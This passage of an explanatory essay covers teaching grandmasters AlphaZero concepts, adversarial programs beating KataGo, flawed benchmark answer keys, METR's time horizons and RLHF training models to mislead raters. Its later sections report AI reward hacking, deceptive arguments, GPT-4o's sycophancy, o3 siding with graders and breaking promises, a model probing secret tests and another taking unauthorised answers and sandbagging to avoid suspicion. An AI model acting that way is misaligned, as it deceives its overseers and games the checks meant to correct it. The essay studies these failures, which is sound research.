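while keeping the weights as small as possible in total, which leaves most of them at zero. Each such *v* is a candidate concept, a quantity that AlphaZero's good plans increase. For plans that work by preventing something, the inequality runs the other way.

This produces many candidates, and most are useless or already familiar. The researchers first tested whether each concept could be taught. They took an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than a fifth of the concept's positions, trained it on some examples, and tested it on others. This removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They then tested for novelty, keeping a concept only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in grandmasters' games. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining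 candidates. Of every thousand candidates, 17 or 18 would survive both filters.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then each tried to learn a few of these concepts. They first solved a set of puzzles unaided, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles shared a concept.

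| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the grandmasters solved 25 per cent of the puzzles before the lesson and 47 per cent afterwards. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero moved it two squares further, to attack, so that Black would push a pawn to drive it away, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakens the defences around Black's king, so the detour is not the waste of time it appears to be. Several moves later, White can give up the queen, the most valuable piece, for a knight and a bishop and still stand better. Without that pawn move, White would be lost. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

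An earlier version of the study, *Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2023), describes cases in which a grandmaster saw AlphaZero's move and wrongly rejected it. In these cases the grandmaster only had to check the move, which is usually easier than finding it, and still misjudged it.

The experiment is small, and Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. If rises and falls were equally likely, 8 or more of the 10 changes would be rises about one time in eighteen. The grandmasters may also have learned only that the answers were strange, and started looking for strange moves. Schut and colleagues think this is less likely because grandmasters routinely look for non-obvious ideas. Giving another group of grandmasters ordinary AlphaZero positions to study would have helped test this. The researchers ran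 that comparison on the AI students, who learned much less from the ordinary positions.

Still, the results suggest that people can raise their judgement towards a system's level, at least when they start near the top. It is unclear how far this can go. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied another grandmaster-level chess program in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*. They detected human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy in its early layers, but accuracy fell to between 50 and 65 per cent in the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength.

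A "correct" answer in Schut's experiment also meant AlphaZero's own move. That was a reasonable standard, because AlphaZero's results had already established its strength. But a student who learns to agree with a program will learn its mistakes too, and even a program far stronger than any person can make very bad ones.

### The weakness in KataGo

By 2022, KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program, and professionals used it to analyse their games. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a second program trained solely to beat it. This adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could query its network about any position, but could not see the network's internal settings.

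A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the first version of the adversary exploited this. It got KataGo to pass while a few hopeless enemy stones were still in KataGo's territory, and under the computer rules in use, that territory then did not count. A simple ban on passing too early stopped this, and the adversary lost all of its next thousand games.

So the researchers trained another adversary against the repaired program. This one got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captured the whole ring. It won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against the original KataGo, which was examining about 4,000 positions per move, enough to make it much stronger than any human. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, it still lost 72 per cent of 50 games. For most of a typical lost game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at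 above 99 per cent, often until one move before the capture.

The adversary scored 97.3 per cent against KataGo, but it was a bad Go player, and amateurs beat it. That score implies an Elo rating about 620 points above KataGo's. The amateurs would have to be rated higher still, although KataGo was far stronger than any human. No set of ratings can represent this, because the amateurs beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats the amateurs.

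Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and a strong Go player, learned the trick by studying the adversary's games. Without computer help, he won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving it a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other people used the method against several other leading programs.

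As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before, though KataGo had been in public use for three years. Go players could see the mistake once shown it, and would avoid it in their own games. Experts had missed it because ordinary opponents, human or machine, did not steer games towards such positions. KataGo's record was superhuman, but it covered only the kinds of game that people and programs normally play.

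KataGo's developers tried to fix the weakness by starting 0.08 per cent of its training games, from December 2022, from positions in which the ring attack was under way. By May 2023 the old adversary hardly ever won. But after more training, it won 47 per cent of 400 games against the repaired KataGo at the earlier superhuman setting, using a variation on the ring attack. The developers kept adding positions, but *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reported new adversaries, one of which won 91 per cent of its games against the strongest KataGo network from the end of 2023. It made KataGo repeatedly give away two stones, and didn't need a ring. This attack worked less well when KataGo searched more deeply, and Wang and colleagues had thought it plausible that much more training on attack positions would make attacks impractical to find. The networks in these studies date from May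 2024 or earlier, so later ones may be harder to beat.

### Work without a final score

Results can replace judgement in Go because the rules define winning, a game is over within hours, and losing does no harm. The same is true of some other work, such as making a program run faster or writing a proof that a computer can check, but not of most work. Schut and colleagues chose chess partly because it is easier to tell whether an idea is useful in chess than in science or medicine. A patient who recovers after taking a model's advice might have recovered anyway. A pension plan may take thirty years to produce a result, and it produces only one. If an AI system writes a bank's security code, the result that would show the code is bad is a break-in, which is the harm the code was meant to prevent.

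Even where scores exist, an overseer needs to know which cases they came from. As a rule of thumb, 30,000 randomly chosen jobs without a serious failure are enough to say with 95 per cent confidence that such failures happen less than once in 10,000 jobs. This holds only if later jobs come from the same mix, nobody chooses jobs to cause a failure, and the system can't tell which jobs are tests.

Wang and colleagues' method of deliberately searching for failures is therefore worth using in fields other than Go. Even in Go, it took a lot of computing, about 14 per cent as much as KataGo's own training. It also relied on the rules of the game to determine when the adversary had won, so anyone searching for failures in a model's medical advice or research plans would first need another way to recognise them.

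## Exams, answer keys and human baselines for AI

For most kinds of work, people recognise a failure by comparing an answer with one an expert has already written. Most well-known AI tests work this way. Specialists write the questions and an answer key, and a program scores the system's answers against the key as a percentage. People also supply a human baseline, which is their score on the same questions or the time they take on the same tasks. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) write in *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* that researchers conventionally consider a problem "solved" when the best system, working alone, beats that baseline.

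An answer key is useful only if the people who write it know the answers. A human baseline also requires people who can do the task in an amount of time that somebody is willing to pay for. Neither requirement was much of a worry when AI systems were weak.

### When the answer key is wrong

Suppose that 5 per cent of a key is wrong. A system that answers every question correctly will disagree with the key on those questions and score 95 per cent. A second system answers only 97 per cent of the soundly keyed questions correctly, but on four in five of the others it gives the same wrong answer as the authors. Its score is

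0.95 × 0.97 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.9615,

or about 96 per cent, which beats the perfect system. This could easily happen in practice, because a model may have learned the same misconception from the same textbook as the author, or may have seen the key itself in training.

Such errors in the answer key hardly matter for weak systems. A system that can answer half the questions correctly loses two or three points because of the faulty key, and one that can answer 60 per cent still scores much higher. But when the leading systems all score between 92 and 96 per cent, their order may depend mainly on which of them give the same wrong answers as the key.

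Harder questions don't necessarily help, because experts make more mistakes on them and the usual way of selecting them raises the share of errors in the key. Test authors often discard every question that current models can answer, which in practice means every question where a model's answer matches the key. If 5 of 100 questions are wrongly keyed, and a model knows half the answers and never matches a wrong key, about 47 sound questions remain along with all 5 faulty ones. The error rate roughly doubles, to nearly 10 per cent. If the model knows 90 per cent of the answers, only 9 or 10 sound questions remain, and about a third of the finished test has the wrong answer in the key.

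### What audits have found

MMLU, a set of nearly 16,000 multiple-choice questions published in 2020, covers 57 subjects from school mathematics to professional law. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema and colleagues (2024) rechecked 5,700 of the questions by hand and estimated that 6.5 per cent of all MMLU questions contain errors. In virology, they found errors in 57 per cent of the questions they examined. They published their corrected sample as MMLU-Redux.

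Humanity's Last Exam was meant to be much harder. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI released it in 2025, with 2,500 questions from nearly a thousand specialists, and kept only questions that the leading models of the time had failed. Its reviewers did not have to verify an answer's reasoning if that would take more than five minutes. FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI for scientific research, later checked the chemistry and biology questions, partly with an AI agent that searches the scientific literature, and reported in July 2025 that published research contradicted about 29 per cent of the answers. The exam's maintainers commissioned their own review of these subjects, put the rate of expert disagreement at about 18 per cent, and started a rolling version that they could keep correcting. The gap between the two figures suggests that even a second round of experts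 cannot always settle which answers are correct.

SWE-bench Verified tests programming with 500 real problems from open-source software projects. It has no written answers, and a model's fix counts as correct if it passes a set of automatic tests. OpenAI created this version in 2024 by paying software developers to remove bad problems from an earlier one. In February 2026, OpenAI reported an audit of 138 problems that its models often failed, and found that at least 59 per cent had flawed tests that would reject a working fix. That is about 82 problems, or at least 16 per cent of the whole set. OpenAI also found that leading models could reproduce some of the original human fixes from memory. It stopped reporting scores on the test and advised other developers to stop too.

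Automatic tests can also be too lenient. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that the software's maintainers rejected half of the AI-written fixes that had passed SWE-bench's tests, because the code was poor or broke the project's conventions.

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests what AI systems can do, audited its collection of 170 mostly software tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that METR removed 15 of them and changed another 53, usually because the description was confusing, there was an easy way to cheat, or the scoring program had a mistake. METR also added 73 tasks, which brought the total to 228.

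### How METR's time horizon works

Percentage scores on different exams can't be compared, and they stop rising once systems approach full marks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) proposes using human working time as the scale instead. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50 per cent success rate.

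METR pays skilled professionals to do each task as fast as they can. Each task usually gets about four attempts (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*). METR discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so one hour and four hours average to two hours. The model then attempts every task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure.

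METR next fits a curve to the results. If *p* is the model's chance of success on a task that takes people *t* minutes, the curve is

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*.

A higher α means a more capable model, and β is how quickly its success falls off as tasks get longer. At *p* = ½ the left side is zero, so log₂ *t* = α/β and the horizon is 2 to the power α/β. For an invented model with α = 4.2 and β = 0.6, that is 2⁷, or 128 minutes. The same model would have an 80 per cent chance of success on tasks of about 26 minutes, so the horizon for reliable work is much shorter than the 50 per cent horizon.

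METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, and that models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The horizon is often mistaken for the length of time a model can work by itself. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks as long as its horizon, rather than being 50% on each. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

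### How far to trust the numbers

The table shows METR's estimates, in minutes, before and after it revised its tasks in January 2026. The ranges are 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Model | Old tasks | New tasks | Range, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | 32–106 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 117–480 |
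| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 170–729 |

GPT-5's horizon rose by 55 per cent although the model had not changed. METR attributes such shifts mainly to the new tasks and to chance. Horizons since 2023 also doubled faster on the new tasks, every 131 days compared with every 165 on the old ones.

The human times are also uncertain. METR had no usable measurement for 29 per cent of the 228 tasks and used an expert's estimate instead, as Nguyen and Fithian report. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, found that horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another. A reported horizon of ten hours could then be anything from about four to 23 hours. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per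 cent, presumably because the people who gave up would have needed longer.

The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in all these variations. This makes sense, because an error that multiplies every human time by the same factor shifts all the horizons together and leaves their ratios unchanged. If the factor grew with task length, the error would not cancel out. ErnestScribbler suspects that METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people, but could not test this without more data.

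Nguyen and Fithian question METR's assumption that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human, under which each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. They let the data determine the shape of the relationship instead, and found that difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for the models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the early progress less impressive than it looked, but it matters less for recent models, which are well past that range. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues more broadly that no existing measure of AI capability has equal steps, so claims that progress is exponential or slowing down are really claims about the chosen measure.

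### Tasks too long to time

By May 2026, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few tasks that the best models failed. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added tasks that should take people far longer than the old ones, and some that were more open-ended (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). They still described the models' capabilities as getting harder to measure.

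Suppose that the best model has a horizon of 27 hours and that horizons double every 3.6 months, or about 110 days. This is between the two doubling times METR calculated in January, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. After a year, or 3.33 doublings, the horizon would be ten times as long, about 270 hours. One person working 40 hours a week would need nearly seven weeks to attempt a task of that length once. Four attempts at each of 31 such tasks, the number of long tasks in the January collection, would take that person more than sixteen years. Even if a different person made each attempt and they all worked at the same time, the horizon would grow by another third before they finished.

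METR was relying on estimates well before then. Of the 31 tasks in the January collection that should take people eight hours or more, it had measured human times for only five and estimated the rest. Estimating is much cheaper than measuring, but it relies on opinion about how long people would take instead of observation.

Sometimes assessments of AI rest on even less evidence. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) judged it a substantial step above an earlier model on tasks with checkable answers. METR based this judgement mainly on one task, speeding up the training of a small language model, and on Anthropic's answers in a questionnaire and an interview.

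Much of the work that people most want to know about has no automatic score. METR asked models to design new tests of AI and had its own researchers rate the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, says that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. It also says that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had reached "borderline above the bar" on such tasks, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The two statements are hard to reconcile, unless a design can narrowly meet the standard and still be useless. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on work like this to stay difficult to establish. There is also a formal argument that a test can reveal only the differences its evaluator can distinguish.

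### Measuring people and AI together

Some critics think comparing a machine with a person is the wrong approach even when the measurements are good. Kulveit and colleagues argue that tests steer research, so a field that rewards models for beating people who work alone will build models to replace them. Such tests also give no credit for useful behavior such as asking a good question, admitting uncertainty or helping a person learn. Kulveit and colleagues cite work by Bansal and others showing that a more accurate model can be a worse teammate, because people find it harder to predict when it will be wrong.

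They propose measuring how much better people do with an AI system than without it. In the first experiment they suggest, software developers fix real bugs under four conditions: a person alone, an AI alone, the two working together in real time, and the two working separately on shared work. The researchers would count the bugs fixed, time the work, and record whether people were right to accept or overrule the AI's suggestions. They would also test the developers without AI before and after the experiment to see whether their skills had improved.

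METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a similar pilot. METR randomly assigned participants one of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave them eight hours of their own working time to make a training program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This design doesn't require estimating how long the task would take someone without AI, so it avoids the need for ever longer human attempts. But it compares one model with another, so by itself it can't show how much of the result is due to the person.

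Hernandez-Orallo, Collins and colleagues argue in *The next Turing tests* (Science, 2026) that the idea of human-like intelligence still shapes how people think about AI, long after researchers gave up the Turing test as a formal benchmark. They propose three broader alternatives, which CHIA, a University of Cambridge research centre, describes in *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026). "Diversity" means judging whether a system has the right mix of strengths and weaknesses for a particular role, rather than where it stands on a single scale up to "superhuman". "Partnership" means judging whether working with it strengthens or weakens people's abilities, and "systemicity" means judging whether using it benefits society as a whole.

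These are sensible questions, but they are harder to answer than whether a program passes its tests. Somebody has to decide what counts as a benefit to society, and the effects may take years to appear. Kulveit and colleagues admit that experiments with people are also slow, expensive and noisy. They suggest using AI models trained to imitate human users in the early rounds, and keeping real participants for systems close to release. They accept that current imitations miss much of people's tiredness, bias and variety. With imitations, the human half of the measurement would also come from a machine.

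### Why people still want the comparison

The main argument for the human baseline is that users and employers deciding whether to give a job to an AI system can usually give it to a person instead, so they need to know which would do it better. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Two of the models top Epoch's own index of AI capabilities, but none of the six met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, which an employer could not have learned from the index.

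Regulators also need comparisons with humans. No driverless car will ever be perfectly safe, so an obvious question is whether it crashes less often than human drivers do. Kulveit and colleagues agree that driverless cars need thorough testing on their own, and say they want to add team measures while keeping the existing ones. Their own experiment includes people working alone, because measuring how much an AI system helps requires knowing how well people do without it. Tests of whether a chatbot would help someone make a biological weapon, which Kulveit and colleagues already count as team measurements, need the same baseline. Their proposal therefore changes what researchers compare with the human baseline, but still depends on having one.

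The comparison also depends on which people are tested. METR's were skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average, but they had no prior knowledge of each task. METR therefore likens its two-hour tasks to two hours' work by a new hire or a freelancer, and says that someone who already knew the project would be quicker. Unlike most jobs, its tasks also come with clear instructions and automatic scoring.

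Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with figures OpenAI and Google published about work inside their own companies. For an 80 per cent chance of success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of that gap may come from the extrapolation, since Naam's horizons were converted from scores on Epoch's index rather than measured directly by METR. But we would expect a large gap if models do much better on self-contained tasks than on work that depends on knowing the company, its code and the people who wrote it.

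## Human raters misled by the models they train

When people misjudge a model's answers during training, as can happen in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model learns to match their mistaken judgments. An error in the answer key used to test a finished model makes its score wrong but doesn't change the model.

### From a rater's choice to a reward

RLHF starts with a model that can already write passable answers. People see two answers to the same question, A and B, and pick the better one. The developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices. It gives each answer a number, *r*, and the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

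P(A preferred) = σ(*r*_A − *r*_B), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)).

If two answers have equal rewards, each has a 0.5 probability of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises an answer's probability to 0.73, and a lead of 2 raises it to 0.88. The developers adjust the reward model to maximize the probability it gives to the choices people actually made. This is the Elo formula on another scale, with answers in place of players and one unit of reward worth about 174 Elo points. Rewards are therefore relative too, and a high reward means only that an answer is likely to beat other answers.

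In the last step, the first model answers many prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the training program adjusts the first model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model replaces human raters in this step because having people judge every answer would cost too much.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time would approve it, and how much reward it gets in training. Training optimises only the reward. If raters tend to favour long or confident answers, the reward model learns to score those answers higher, because it learns only from people's choices.

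### Why raters' errors become a target

Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that raters approve or reject one answer at a time, and that they approve 90 per cent of correct answers. An honest model is right 60 per cent of the time, and 20 per cent of its wrong answers get past the raters. Its approval rate is

0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.62.

A persuasive model is right only 55 per cent of the time, but half of its wrong answers get past the raters:

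0.55 × 0.90 + 0.45 × 0.50 = 0.72.

Training favours the persuasive model. A developer who watched only the approval rate would see a gain of ten points, although the model had got worse and the raters' error rate had doubled from 14 to 28 per cent. Training would have favoured the persuasive model even if raters had approved only slightly more than 28 per cent of its wrong answers.

Persuasion gains a model more approval when the questions are harder. For the honest model, raising accuracy by one percentage point adds 0.7 points of approval, and raising the share of its wrong answers that raters accept by one point adds 0.4. So persuasion is the quicker way to gain approval only if it is much easier to improve than accuracy, which is likely when the questions are beyond the model's ability. For a model that is already right 95 per cent of the time, getting raters to accept another percentage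 point of its wrong answers adds only 0.05 points. The risk is therefore greatest on difficult work, which raters also find hardest to check.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "judge hacking" for cases where an AI system exploits its judges' biases. The system need not intend to deceive, because training will strengthen a misleading habit if it raises the reward.

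### Testing it on people

Wen's team tested whether this would happen to real people when nobody had set out to build a misleading model. They used two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model chose between the right answer to a question about a long passage and the most popular wrong answer, then argued for its choice. In the programming task, the model wrote a program to solve a problem, and an average of 34 automatic tests determined whether it worked.

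The researchers tried two reward models for the reading task. They trained a general one on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare chatbots' answers, and a task-specific one on people's ratings of arguments about such passages. Because they had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model for programming, they watched how people checked programs. People typically wrote two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests in each set. This reward agreed with individual raters almost as closely as the raters agreed with one another (a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.63).

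The raters were 35 experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and ten engineering and computer science students who knew the programming language. The readers had three minutes for each reading question and could consult the passage, while the students had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups judged answers from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which, and were paid more for correct judgments.

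RLHF barely changed how often the models were right, but it changed the raters' verdicts a good deal.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

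In the second row, the raters ended up wrong more than half the time, which is worse than flipping a coin. They kept trying after RLHF, using the full three minutes on the reading questions as they had before, and spending slightly longer on the programs. The decline was widespread, with between 71 and 90 per cent of the raters getting worse, depending on the task and reward.

Before RLHF, the reading model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards, they were consistent, and their invented statistics and selective quotations were more convincing. Incorrect programs written before RLHF typically failed the first test a rater wrote, while later ones could pass all of the rater's tests. The later programs were also harder to read, so raters had to rely more on their own tests. In one case, the earlier program passed 58 per cent of the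 full set of tests and the later one only 27 per cent, but people found the earlier program's error easier to spot.

Wen and colleagues also tested a detector that looks for signs of misbehaviour in a model's internal activations. It had been nearly perfect at spotting bad code from a model deliberately trained to write it, but it did little better than guessing on the programs from this experiment.

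### What the models could not see

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the experiment's code and found that the reward model in the reading task was given the question, the two options and the argument, but not the passage. The model being trained received a passage cut so short that 86 to 88 per cent of the questions could not be answered from it. It could therefore hardly become more accurate, and persuasion was almost the only way to get a higher reward.

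Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model. They gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer base model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent. With the newer model and the passages cut again, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. So the original result seems to have depended on the model or prompt as well as the missing text.

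Wen's team replied, in the version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, that cutting long texts is common in this kind of training, and that a reward model without the passage resembles a rater with no time to read it. The second point is a fair defence of what the reward model saw, but it doesn't explain why the model in training should have to answer questions about a passage it mostly couldn't see, and the critics seem to be right about that.

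The critics did not repeat the part with human raters, who did have the passage and still approved 70 per cent of the wrong answers after RLHF, compared with 47 per cent before. The critics didn't retrain the programming model either, although they found that about a third of the problem descriptions were also missing their endings. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a model trained for approval can mislead careful people when it has little chance of being right, but weak evidence of how often ordinary RLHF produces such a model.

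### The GPT-4o update

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. They say this has already happened in commercial products, through feedback from users rather than paid raters. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that made it markedly more sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users at the expense of good advice. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

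OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI initially thought that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone but had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because several things changed at once, it isn't clear how much the new reward contributed.

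The checks before release did not stop the update. OpenAI's automatic tests of behaviour looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also tried the new version on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. That trial was poorly suited to detecting sycophancy, because it measured users' approval, which the model had been partly trained on.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They had talked to it at length and knew how OpenAI wanted it to behave, whereas a user's thumbs-up may mean only that the answer was pleasant. OpenAI released the model anyway because users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. It now says it will add tests for sycophancy and block a release over such impressions, even when the metrics are good. Human judgement failed here both as a training signal and as a way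 to evaluate the model, but it also provided the only warning.

### Siding with the grader

The judge in training can also be a program. When a model learns to write code, an automatic grader may run the code and reward the model for passing certain tests. The model could learn to do what users and developers want, or whatever the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards the right things, watching the model won't reveal which it has learned.

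Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, used a language model to write thousands of fake articles, memos and style guides. They then trained two copies of the model under study on these documents, which changed what it treated as fact. For one copy, the documents described a grader that prefers single quotation marks in code and users who prefer double ones. For the other, the preferences were the other way round. The measure is

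(share of code with single quotes when only the grader prefers them) − (share when only the users prefer them).

A positive result means that the model sides with the grader over users. The documents have to describe a conflict between the two, because a model that had learned only about the grader might assume that users wanted the same thing and follow the grader to serve them.

Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on models they had trained to please a known party, and it usually identified that party. They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 without safety training, taken from four stages of a reinforcement learning run. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions sided more with the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. Their choices changed little in conflicts that did not involve the grader, so they had not simply become more responsive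 to whatever the documents contained. The rise was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks, but smaller and less consistent on the other two.

Quotation marks are harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could then keep the promise or break it to finish the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

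| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended far more on what it had learned about the grader. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed a similar pattern. These versions were not the finished product, and their information about the grader was invented. Even so, the results make it harder to trust good behaviour in a test, since a model may behave well only because it expects the test to reward that. Punishing bad behaviour in training may not help if the model only learns which behaviour the grader punishes.

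### Better raters and more time

Judge hacking works only when judges make mistakes, so better judges should reduce it. In the worked example, training would again favour the honest model if raters approved fewer than 28 per cent of the persuasive model's wrong answers. Raters might achieve this with more skill, more time, or tools that help them find errors.

Wen and colleagues did not vary their raters' skill or time, so we can't tell from their main results how much either would help. The people whose ratings trained the task-specific reward model worked without a time limit, yet the share of wrong answers that Wen's raters approved still rose by 24 percentage points. But that reward model was not given the passages, so it could learn to recognize convincing arguments but little about whether they were true.

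Carro and colleagues tested something similar to giving judges extra time. They let people without expertise in the subject question a single AI adviser about a scientific or technological claim. The adviser was told to argue for one of two answers, which could be the wrong one. The judges became more confident, but their accuracy barely changed, going from 51 to 49 per cent. The adviser had not been through RLHF with these judges, so the result shows only that being able to ask questions does not by itself protect people from a persuasive model.

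Recruiting more raters of the usual kind may not be enough either. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected ratings on 3,957 questions, such as whether a plan was unsafe or a model was lying. Panels of three raters, working without AI help, were right 62.5 per cent of the time, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right 65.3 per cent of the time. On the questions that Sonnet got wrong, the panels were right only 36.7 per cent of the time. The researchers had chosen tasks that are hard for models, so raters may do better on ordinary ones, but hard questions are also the ones on which a model can gain most by persuading raters.

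For some work, better raters may not exist. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of judging how much an experiment on one AI system reveals about whether a different system is scheming. Experts may disagree about this however much time they have.

### Checkable rewards

Another remedy is to reward correctness wherever a program can check it. Wen and colleagues also trained models on the true answers to the reading questions and on the full sets of programming tests, then had people judge the results. Accuracy rose, and the share of wrong answers that people approved rose much less than before. On the reading task, the models' explanations were often unconvincing because the training had not rewarded good ones. This left raters unsure, which is much safer than leaving them confident in a wrong judgment.

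In the programming task, both rewards came from automatic tests. The model that misled people had trained on only the two easiest tests, while the better model had trained on all of them. So a reward that a computer can check helps only to the extent that the check covers what people want. The grader in Højmark's experiment was also automatic, and the late version of o3 still followed the grader rather than its developers.

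Newer models have also found ways around such checks. Højmark and colleagues cite METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in which the model hid code in its early submissions to extract information about a task's secret tests. They also cite Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos, which describes a model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A person who saw that score would have had less reason to investigate than if the model had copied the answers.

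Developers can also replace human raters with AI models, which are cheaper and don't get tired, but these can be misled too. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), AI judges checked solutions to puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from examples. In 89 to 100 per cent of cases where they approved a wrong answer, they had accepted the solver's rule and worked through the solver's examples without testing the rule properly. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that models exploit AI judges' weaknesses less when they argue against each other in training.

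*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that developers should use people's approval in training only if they also audit it against an independent measure. In the worked example, 13 per cent of the honest model's approved answers are wrong, compared with 31 per cent of the persuasive model's. A thorough check of about a hundred approved answers from each would usually reveal the difference, and would take far less work than checking everything. But the auditors must be able to find the right answer when the raters could not, and must keep their results out of training, or the model will start learning to satisfy the auditors too.

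## Reviewers helped by AI

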